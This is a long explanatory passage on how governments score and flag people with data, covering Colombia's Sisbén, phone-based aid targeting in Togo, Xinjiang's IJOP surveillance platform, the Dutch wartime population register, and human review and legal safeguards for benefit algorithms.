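In 2003 Colombia introduced a new version of Sisbén with a different questionnaire and a secret formula. Notas de Política, a policy series from the Universidad de los Andes, reported in 2010 that the new version no longer counted income, which people could easily misstate. It relied mainly on the official classification of the family's neighbourhood. It resisted manipulation better, but within seven years there were signs of tampering with the neighbourhood classification. The planning department designed a third version that left the classification out. The policy note recommends continually renewing Sisbén so that politicians and families have less time to learn how to cheat.

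Secrecy also harms honest applicants, who cannot check whether the office has applied the formula correctly. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a way to publish the formula while limiting the damage from people gaming it. They measured how easily people could change each kind of behaviour, then gave less weight to the kinds that were easy to change.

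In their model, changing a behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is higher for behaviour that is harder to change. If the rule pays *b* per unit, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by *b*/*c* units. At a reward of 2 per unit, someone will change a behaviour with a *c* of 0.1 by 20 units, but one with a *c* of 4 by only half a unit. A designer who knows these costs can predict how people will respond to a rule before using it.

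They tested the method in Nairobi on adults with smartphones, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some of the weekly challenges, which Björkegren and colleagues (2026) describe in an online appendix, paid participants for a single action, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent in the evening. They used the responses to estimate how hard each action was to change. By these estimates, changing the number of calls people made was about 14 times as hard as changing the number of texts they sent.

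Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a gaming-resistant one, and showed only some of them the formula. Revealing the formula reduced performance by 23 per cent for the standard rules and 9.3 per cent for the gaming-resistant ones. The margins of error are wide, at about 12 and 8 percentage points, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agencies have alternatives to secrecy.

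The method depends on correctly measuring how hard it is for people to change the phone behavior being scored, and such experiments take time. The researchers also tried asking people hypothetical questions. According to their model, this would have achieved about four-fifths of the gain from the experiments for a published rule that predicted income, but none of it for one that predicted intelligence. The participants in the Kenyan experiment were individuals playing for small sums with their own phones. The experiment did not test a rule against anyone like a mayor who can have thousands of records altered before an election, and for whom the difficulty and rewards of manipulation are very different.

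### Phone records in Togo

Togo launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020 for people who had lost work in the COVID-19 lockdowns. People registered by phone, and those who qualified received about $10 every two weeks as mobile money. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. The government therefore used the voter register, and first paid people in and around the capital, Lomé, who had declared an informal occupation.

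Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government extend the programme to the countryside. Wealth estimates based on satellite images identified the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The researchers then surveyed phone subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from their phone use. The expansion had enough money for 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers compared methods by how many of the poorest 29 per cent each would reach.

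The researchers ran the test twice, once with a 2020 phone survey of 8,915 people in the poorest cantons and once with a national household survey from 2018 and 2019. The second test simulated a hypothetical national programme.

| Share of the poorest 29% reached | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Novissi's original occupation rule | 22% | 24% |
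| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Index of possessions | 30% | 54% |
| Up-to-date proxy means test | Not tested | 63% |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than any other method the government could have used, while Novissi's original rule would have done worse than a lottery. Nationally, the phone model was only slightly better than choosing the poorest cantons, and a simple rule of paying farm workers first did better than both. Aiken and colleagues calculate that the model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors (poor people wrongly left out) than the geographic methods Togo was considering. But it made 9 to 35 per cent more of these errors than methods that require a full register of households.

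The rural result is also less certain than it looks, because the phone survey could not measure consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test as their measure of true poverty, and that test captured only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. People without access to a mobile phone could not receive the money, whatever the model predicted.

The model missed more than half of the poorest people in the areas it was built for, but Togo had no better option. The government had about $4 million for the 154,238 people registered in the rural programme. Paying everyone equally would have given each person about $26, while paying only the poorest 29 per cent would have given them about $89 each. A government that refuses to score people has to spread the money thinly, choose recipients by place or occupation, or let officials decide. In Colombia, some officials favoured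 voters they hoped to win over.

### How quickly poverty scores go out of date

Aiken and colleagues attribute much of the phone model's success to a survey done just before the expansion. When they used a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent. A fall of that size would reduce the rural programme's precision from 47 per cent to between 40 and 42 per cent, barely better than choosing the poorest prefectures.

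Ordinary proxy means tests, which more than 50 low- and middle-income countries use, also become less accurate over time. In a preliminary draft of *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) studied repeated surveys of the same households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They estimate that even an up-to-date test misses 37.1 per cent of the poorest households when a programme covers 30 per cent of the population, and that this error rate rises by about 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update. Governments typically wait five to eight years between updates, and at that rate the test would by then miss between 46 and 51 per cent.

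Most of this loss comes from outdated information about households. Children are born, adults move out, and families buy or sell livestock. In Rwanda, 87 per cent of households changed size within four years. The model also becomes outdated as the relationship between possessions and consumption changes, a form of concept shift. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock found that outdated household information reduced accuracy about three times as much as an outdated model.

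Interviewing all the households again matters more than retraining the model, but it also costs more. In the median country for which the researchers had data, new interviews would cost about $31 million, while a sample survey to retrain the model would cost about $1.3 million. A government that only retrains the model saves money but leaves most of the problem in place. After weighing these costs against the value of aid that goes to the wrong people, the researchers conclude that most programmes should update both the household data and the model every one to three years.

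Neighbours may sometimes predict poverty better than a formula. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso that compared a proxy means test with community rankings. At first the test was better at finding people with low consumption, but after one year the community rankings were better. Villagers had given more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty. Their rankings also became less accurate over time, so they needed updating too. The paper proposes combining the two methods and keeping the results of earlier surveys, which are usually discarded at each update.

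More complex models do not necessarily help when conditions change. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes an international competition to estimate poverty rates, in which models that worked well within one year could fail in another. Another post on the World Bank's data blog explains why such models miss sudden crises. A family that loses its income in a drought still has the same roof and schooling, so the estimate from a model that relies on those facts does not change.

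Phone use can change much faster than the housing features, such as a roof, that a proxy means test uses to estimate poverty. But the researchers judged the rural model in Togo against such a test, so their results cannot show how well the model found people whom the pandemic had just made poor.

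## Scoring and flagging people in China

Police in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to find people to question and detain. It drew on many kinds of data, including phone records, which Togo used to find poor villagers and send them money. The IJOP, social credit and the health codes of the COVID-19 pandemic were separate systems with different purposes, though foreign accounts often confuse the IJOP with the other two.

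### Social credit

China's social credit system, which the central government planned in 2014, consists mostly of company records and of blacklists kept by separate agencies. China has no single national score for its citizens. The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court and names people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. They cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they comply. The ban is a fixed rule that involves no AI or prediction. By the end of 2018, the courts had made about 12.8 million entries and blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets.

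A few cities tried scoring their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each adult with 1,000 points, then added points for things such as volunteering and deducted them for things such as traffic offences. The payments company Ant ran a commercial score, Sesame Credit, which its customers could choose to use. Foreign reports often described these separate schemes as a single nationwide rating of every citizen, and that idea also influenced the debate about the EU's ban on social scoring.

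The court's blacklist probably had little to do with detentions in Xinjiang. *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, compared nearly 200 identity numbers from a leaked list of detainees with the blacklist and found two matches. That is about 1 per cent, roughly the share expected among Chinese adults in general, though the sample is too small to be sure.

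### Health codes and the Henan depositors

In February 2020 the city of Hangzhou introduced a colour code on residents' phones that showed whether they might be carrying COVID-19. Other places soon copied it. A green code let its holder travel and enter buildings. In Hangzhou, a yellow code meant up to seven days of isolation and a red one fourteen. Local governments based the colours on people's own declarations, test results and phone locations, using rules they never published in full.

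The codes flagged many people by mistake. In November 2021, officials in Chengdu flagged about 82,000 people because their phones had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-metre square as a patient's phone. In a big city, thousands of people can be in such a square without meeting.

In April 2022, four small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. When they scanned the health code on arrival, it turned red, although they had no known contact with Covid-19.

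The city's inquiry found that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Of these depositors, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code without going there, so infection control cannot explain their red codes. The city blamed two officials for acting without authority and punished five people in all. Because the city was investigating itself, its findings are weak evidence of how high up the order came from. Depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou to protest again in July, and men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then began to repay the smaller accounts.

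Testing the code's accuracy would not have revealed the false red codes. Zhengzhou has more than 12 million residents, so even if all 1,317 people had lived there, they would have lowered the system's accuracy by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A log of who changed each code, and why, would have exposed the officials immediately.

### What the Xinjiang police collected

Much of what outsiders know about IJOP comes from the mobile app that officials used with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes the questions and instructions that officials saw. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so the central system that sent the instructions is still largely unknown.

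China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. It drew on street cameras, some with facial recognition, and on devices that recorded the identifying numbers of nearby phones and computers. Petrol stations made drivers swipe an identity card before filling up. Some checkpoints had "data doors", which looked like security gates but also recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walked through. The platform also seems to have received records of electricity use and package deliveries.

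Officials gathered the rest of the information in person. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 staff from government agencies and state companies to visit people's homes regularly, and there is no evidence that families could refuse the visits. The app had fields for each person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religion and relatives, and linked the entries to their national identity number.

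### How the rules generated flags

Most of the rules visible in the app have the form "if *a*, then *b*". For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, an officer must find out why. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also used models trained on data. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese official documents, has described the system as machine learning that replaces human judgement. The app contains little evidence of this, and Human Rights Watch suspects that the platform was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

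The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams, people who had returned from abroad, and anyone who had stopped using a smartphone, rarely used the front door, or had more children than the birth limits allowed. Officers also had to record whether a person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype.

These signs were too common to pick out a small number of dangerous people. One leaked bulletin concerned Zapya, an app for sending files between phones. According to ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App*, officials counted more than 1.8 million users among the Uyghurs, Xinjiang's largest minority, who are mostly Muslim. Nearly 4,000 of these users, about one in 450, were what the authorities called "unauthorized imams". Even if every unauthorized imam had been a threat, which the authorities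 had not shown, more than 99 per cent of the users flagged for having Zapya would have been flagged wrongly.

Flags also spread through families. The app sent officers to question people whose relatives had moved, gone abroad or taken a new phone number. Suppose a platform flags 1 per cent of people at random, then flags everyone who has one of those people among ten close relatives. It would flag about 10 per cent of the population in total, because the chance that neither a person nor any of her ten relatives is in the first group is 0.99¹¹, or about 90 per cent. The increase would be smaller in practice because real flags would cluster in certain families.

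### What followed a flag

The central system sent officers "investigative missions" through a phone app. If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer visited and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work, farming or "no explanation". The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate further. When the system recognized someone at a checkpoint, the app instructed officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

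In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published four leaked bulletins and a manual for running the detention camps. One bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), gives the results for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
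|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | |

Officials detained 16,389 people, or two-thirds of those flagged. The share is 89 per cent if we exclude the people they could not detain and the 419 the bulletin doesn't account for. The Irish Times' *China Cables* similarly concludes that officials judged almost everyone the platform identified was worth detaining. The bulletin has no category for people officials checked and cleared, though the 419 may include some.

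The checks turned up bad records. Some people on the list had moved away, some had died and other people were using their documents, and some phones belonged to someone other than the registered owner. The party command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, rather than treating the errors as reasons to doubt the match. It also told officials to take harsher measures against people with several tags, so a faulty record could add to the punishment for a lawful phone call.

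An official who had worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that each area had quotas for arrests. Officials filled the quotas with people who argued with neighbours, drank or seemed lazy, and accused them of extremism. Later, the officials grew tired of the endless missions, so they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. This is one person's account, but it suggests that IJOP may have affected who went to the camps more than how many did, since officials with a quota to fill would have found people without it.

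The leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture contains more than 2,000 names. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was on it because the platform had flagged four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for holding about 10 per cent of the people on the list, but did not allege that any of them had committed or planned violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of something a relative or associate had done.

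Release from detention did not remove the flag. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre and moved freely for a week afterwards. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that the list changed daily and advised him to stay at home.

### The government's denial and the position now

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism, where trainees had full personal freedom. Mulvenon, who examined the documents for ICIJ, found that they matched the format of other classified Chinese papers. The embassy's account is hard to reconcile with the manual's instructions to staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year.

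The government also argued that the measures had worked, since Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Rioting in the regional capital, Urumqi, had killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers had killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. But locking up as many as a million people, the usual estimate for the camps, may well prevent some attacks no matter who they are, so the absence of attacks is no evidence that the platform flagged the right people.

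In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's actions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Some camps appear to have closed since then, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison, and mass surveillance continues. Human Rights Watch also cites an estimate by the Xinjiang Victims Database, an international group, that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detention. Nobody outside the government knows what has happened to many of them. The Chinese government rejects these criticisms and says its priority is social stability.

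*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) traces purchases of surveillance technology and finds the same basic structure in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong as in Xinjiang. The study uses more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The state produced many of these records itself, so they are harder to dismiss than the testimony of exiles, but they don't show how police use the equipment. By January 2020, the company that built IJOP had also won a contract worth about US$43 million for a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia.

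### Error, abuse and change of purpose

Correcting IJOP's errors would not have made it harmless. Police in Urumqi also forced residents to install an app that made very few errors. It compared the files on their phones with a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" files. The app compared hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, so a match almost certainly meant that the phone held that exact file.

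Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police used the app to search 1.2 million phones and found files from a police list on about 1,400 of them. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that 57 per cent of the roughly 1,000 different files found were common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, and 4 per cent called for violence. But only 12 per cent of the flagged phones contained common religious material, while about 42 per cent contained violent or gruesome material and nearly half contained files that the researchers could not identify. Only about 56 phones contained a call for violence. The app detected the files it was set up to detect, and the injustice lay in which files the police listed and how they treated the people who had them.

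| What goes wrong | Example | What more accurate data would do |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags people its operators did not mean to flag | UK child benefit suspensions | Reduce the harm |
| The system flags the people an abusive authority wants | The Urumqi phone searches | Help the authority find more of them |
| Officials use a system or its data for a new purpose | Red codes for bank depositors | Nothing, or make the new use more effective |

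IJOP failed in all of these ways. It flagged dead people by mistake, but it was working as intended when it flagged Ms. T. Officials also used data collected for policing to vet applicants for poverty aid and, in Turpan, to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China, which was often coerced.

Using a system for a new purpose changes the conditions of use, but it is not a form of distribution shift. The distribution of facts about people, *p*(*x*), and the relationship between those facts and the correct answer, *p*(*y*|*x*), may both stay the same while officials do something different with the answer. An accuracy test would then give the same result before and after the change, because it only compares the system's answers with the truth.

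Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 200 members of a religious minority, and better records raise the number its register correctly identifies from 160 to 198. The improvement would help officials who use the register to plan cemeteries provide graves in the right place for 38 more families, but it would also help police find 38 more people if a new government used the register to make arrests.

### The Dutch population register

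The Netherlands had such a change of government in May 1940, when Germany invaded. Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since the nineteenth century. In the 1930s an official named Jacob Lentz reorganized them so that each resident had one card, which followed the resident to a new address. The cards recorded religion. The Dutch state had built the system for ordinary administration, and it served that purpose very well.

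In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and the Germans classed about 140,000 of them as full Jews. Lentz's office compiled the results into a central list. Lentz also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews. In Amsterdam, city staff used the records to draw a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews.

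The Germans and their helpers deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and only about 5,000 returned. Nearly three-quarters of the country's Jews died, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have argued that the thorough Dutch registration system contributed to the difference. At the Belgian rate, about 46,000 fewer people would have died, but the register cannot account for all of those deaths because the two countries also differed in other ways.

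Belgium also had population registers, though they did not record religion, and its occupiers also made Jews register. In France, the Paris police used a large card index of Jews for their round-ups. It also mattered that in the Netherlands committed Nazis ran the civil administration, the deportations continued with few interruptions, and the flat, crowded country had few remote places to hide.

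The register also doesn't easily explain why survival rates varied within the Netherlands. Marnix Croes found that the share of Jews who survived ranged from about a fifth in some provinces to about half in others, although the whole country used the same system. He attributes part of the variation to how fiercely the local security police hunted people in hiding.

Most Jews obeyed the order to register, so the pre-war cards were not the only source of names. Many feared the penalties, and some must have known that their religion was already on file, which made it riskier not to register. The records were probably most useful to the Germans in 1942, when they could still send summonses to people's home addresses. Address cards were little help in finding people who had gone into hiding, so the Germans paid informers and bounty hunters to find them. One group of Dutch bounty hunters, the Henneicke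 Column, caught more than 8,000 Jews in 1943.

On the night of 27 March 1943, a resistance group disguised as policemen blew up and set fire to the Amsterdam register. The fire destroyed about 15 per cent of the cards. By then the deportation trains had been running for eight months, and a duplicate set of identity card records was in The Hague.

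## Human review, appeal and law

Human review and appeal protect people only if the government wants to find its mistakes. They would have done little for people the police in Xinjiang or the German occupiers of the Netherlands meant to harm. The benefit systems in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK were supposed to pay the right people the right amount, so a working safeguard could have prevented much of the damage. They all had some safeguards. For example, Dutch officials reviewed every application the risk model selected, and Australians could challenge a debt raised under Robodebt before a tribunal.

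### Can a reviewer catch the error?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may disagree with the machine, and some ask for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the system and weighs other evidence.

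A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but an agency can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result without properly reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organization that receives the score draws strongly on it.

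Green's main objection is that even reviewers who take the job seriously do it badly. Automation bias leads them to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to act on false flags despite contrary evidence. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but mostly to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training has not removed automation bias in experiments, and explanations of a machine's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

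Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight make bad systems easier to adopt, because politicians and the public assume somebody will catch the errors. When nobody does, the blame falls on a caseworker who had no say in the design. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using any system it trusts only when staff frequently overrule it.

For part of the period after the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a Pennsylvania child-welfare score, was introduced in 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions to see whether reviewers notice errors in real work.

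The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", which meant a screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all reports with this label, but only 57 per cent of those given it in error. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The visits suggest they were right, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

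This is good evidence that people don't simply obey a score. It is less reassuring about false accusations, because screeners still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory". Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high. They may have worried more about missing an abused child than about visiting a family unnecessarily. In a benefits office, a score that is too high can lead to a needless investigation or a stopped payment.

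The screeners also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The Dutch officials who received files labelled "high risk", with no reason given, were in a much weaker position. Human review probably works best when the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time, and permission to disagree. A law that only requires a human decision does not guarantee any of these.

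### Field trials in child protection

A better test is whether people do better with a score than without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial covering 4,681 children whom callers had reported to child protection in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. They saw no score for the rest. If callers reported a family again, it stayed in the same group.

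The score came from a logistic regression trained on about 500,000 past reports. If one child later went into care and another did not, the model rated the first child as higher risk about 76 per cent of the time. The teams did not have to use the score but, according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not directly distort. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

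| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without score | Change with score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, though none of the changes is conclusive on its own. Injury visits fell by 21 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. An index combining the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.046. That only just passes the usual test for significance, and Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but not this way of combining them, so another trial should check the result.

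The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. They seem to have spent less effort on reconstructing a family's history and more on finding out what had changed. The score predicted which children were at high risk, while the workers could consider whether another visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

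Black children with low scores had been far more likely than other low-scoring children to face an investigation, and the gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Allegheny County has a much larger Black population, but no randomized trial. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely than white children to face an investigation, and the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half. By the study's measures, needless investigations and missed cases became less common for both groups, but those measures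 depend on later removals, which the same agency helps to decide. Two of the three researchers also helped build the tool.

In another western US county, a technical limitation let screening teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and handled more of their other cases less intrusively, but the effects were small and faded over time. The comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because Haim and Vaithianathan did not know which earlier meetings were in the morning.

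Grimon and Mills also describe a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) at a different agency. Teams with a score talked for slightly less time, but the trial was too small to show whether children were safer. The trial randomly decided each day which teams would see scores, so a family without a score the first time could get one if it was reported again. Together, these studies show that a risk score can help experienced workers, but that an agency cannot assume it will. None of them tested a system that stops payments or issues debts, so they provide little evidence about such systems.

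### Notice and hearing before payment stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. New York already let people respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards. The Court held this was not enough, because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting, and little chance of preparing a good case. The earlier hearing had to let recipients speak to an impartial decision-maker and question the witnesses against them.

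Whether an agency stops payments before or after it reviews a case determines who bears the loss from an error. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive $100 a week, 600 of them are entitled to the money, and each case takes six weeks to settle. If the agency stops all the payments at once, entitled people go without $360,000. If it keeps paying until it decides, it pays $240,000 to people who are not entitled. The agency can absorb that loss and may recover some of it, but a family that misses six weeks' income may lose its home, and a successful appeal cannot reverse an eviction.

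An appeal also requires the person who lost the money to start it. Green points out that many people do not know they can ask for a review or lack the means to pursue one. One Robodebt victim won in 2017 on an argument that applied to everyone with an averaged debt, but the department continued the scheme for more than two years. A rule that requires the agency to check before it acts also protects people who never appeal.

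The Supreme Court limited *Goldberg* in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The Court thought mistakes were less likely in disability cases because those cases depend largely on medical reports. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a data match that is wrong more than half the time.

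Congress addressed such matches in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Before cutting a benefit because of a match, a federal agency must generally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found, and give her time to contest it, usually 30 days if the programme has no other deadline. An agency can sometimes skip the independent check if an internal board is highly confident that the data are accurate. Under a rule like this, Robodebt officials would have needed pay records from the employer before raising a debt, and HMRC would have had to look at more than airline data before stopping child benefit.

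A hearing is of little use to people who cannot find out why their benefits were cut. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret formula. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court sided with her because the contractor had not disclosed the formula's inputs or explained its result in her case, which left her no way to show that the formula was wrong.

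A child welfare office cannot always give a parent 30 days' notice before visiting, because the delay may endanger the child. In such cases the agency has to act on uncertain information, and the quality of the first decision matters more.

### Limiting the damage from a rollout

An agency can also limit how many people a fault affects before anyone notices it. Suppose an agency stops 2,000 payments a week, 40 per cent of them wrongly, and takes five weeks to settle the first cases. By then it has wrongly stopped 4,000 payments. With a cap of 50 a week, like the one HMRC adopted when it restarted its child benefit checks, it would have wrongly stopped 100.

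A sample of 200 finished cases would almost certainly reveal a fall in precision as large as HMRC's 16-point drop between pilot and rollout, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. At 50 cases a week, that is four weeks of cases. But the agency must wait until nearly all of them have closed before measuring precision, because the people who reply quickly are often not typical.

The agency should also repeat the test whenever the staff, letter, data or law changes, and it should check fairness as well as accuracy. In the Bristol crime data, Bo and colleagues tried four standard ways of making a small neural network's errors more equal between wards with many and few Chinese residents. All four narrowed the gap on the random test, so a council that ran only that test would have adopted a remedy that made the problem worse. On the 2022 data, all four widened the gap, and one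 increased it from about 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people.

Agencies often monitor successful appeals, but these can understate the number of mistakes. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong, and one in ten of the wronged people appeals and wins, it sees 40 reversals and may conclude that 96 per cent of its decisions were sound. Rechecking a random sample of 100 decisions would find about 40 mistakes, or 40 per cent. Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong only when staff reviewed its findings, including uncontested ones.

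If a system fails, the agency needs people who can do the work without it. Green notes that automation can erode the skills of the staff who would have to take over. Allegheny's tool gave no score for 7.5 per cent of reports, so the county's screeners kept some practice in deciding without one. An agency that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers may keep using a faulty system because it has no other way to process claims.

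Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the system, and should decide in advance which results would require stopping it. In Amsterdam, a senior city official cancelled the welfare pilot although its managers wanted another year. The evidence for these measures comes from cases like this and from arithmetic, not from trials, but the measures cost little compared with refunding hundreds of thousands of people.

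### Courts and legislation

A court can stop an entire system, though it may take years. In February 2020, the district court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, which combined records from many Dutch agencies to flag people for possible welfare and tax fraud. The government had mainly used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended after its legislation had been in force for more than five years. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on data sharing between public bodies and companies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

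Katyal wants courts to examine government algorithms more strictly when they disadvantage minorities. She starts from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, which suggested that judges should look harder at laws affecting groups that cannot protect themselves through politics. She argues that people missing from a model's training data are in a similar position. But people can sue only if they know that an algorithm affected them, and Katyal notes that many never find out.

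The EU's AI Act tries to set requirements before harm occurs. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The ban would not normally stop a benefits office from using AI to choose claims for review based on benefit records. But an AI system used this way can fall into the Act's high-risk category, which covers AI used to decide who qualifies for public benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

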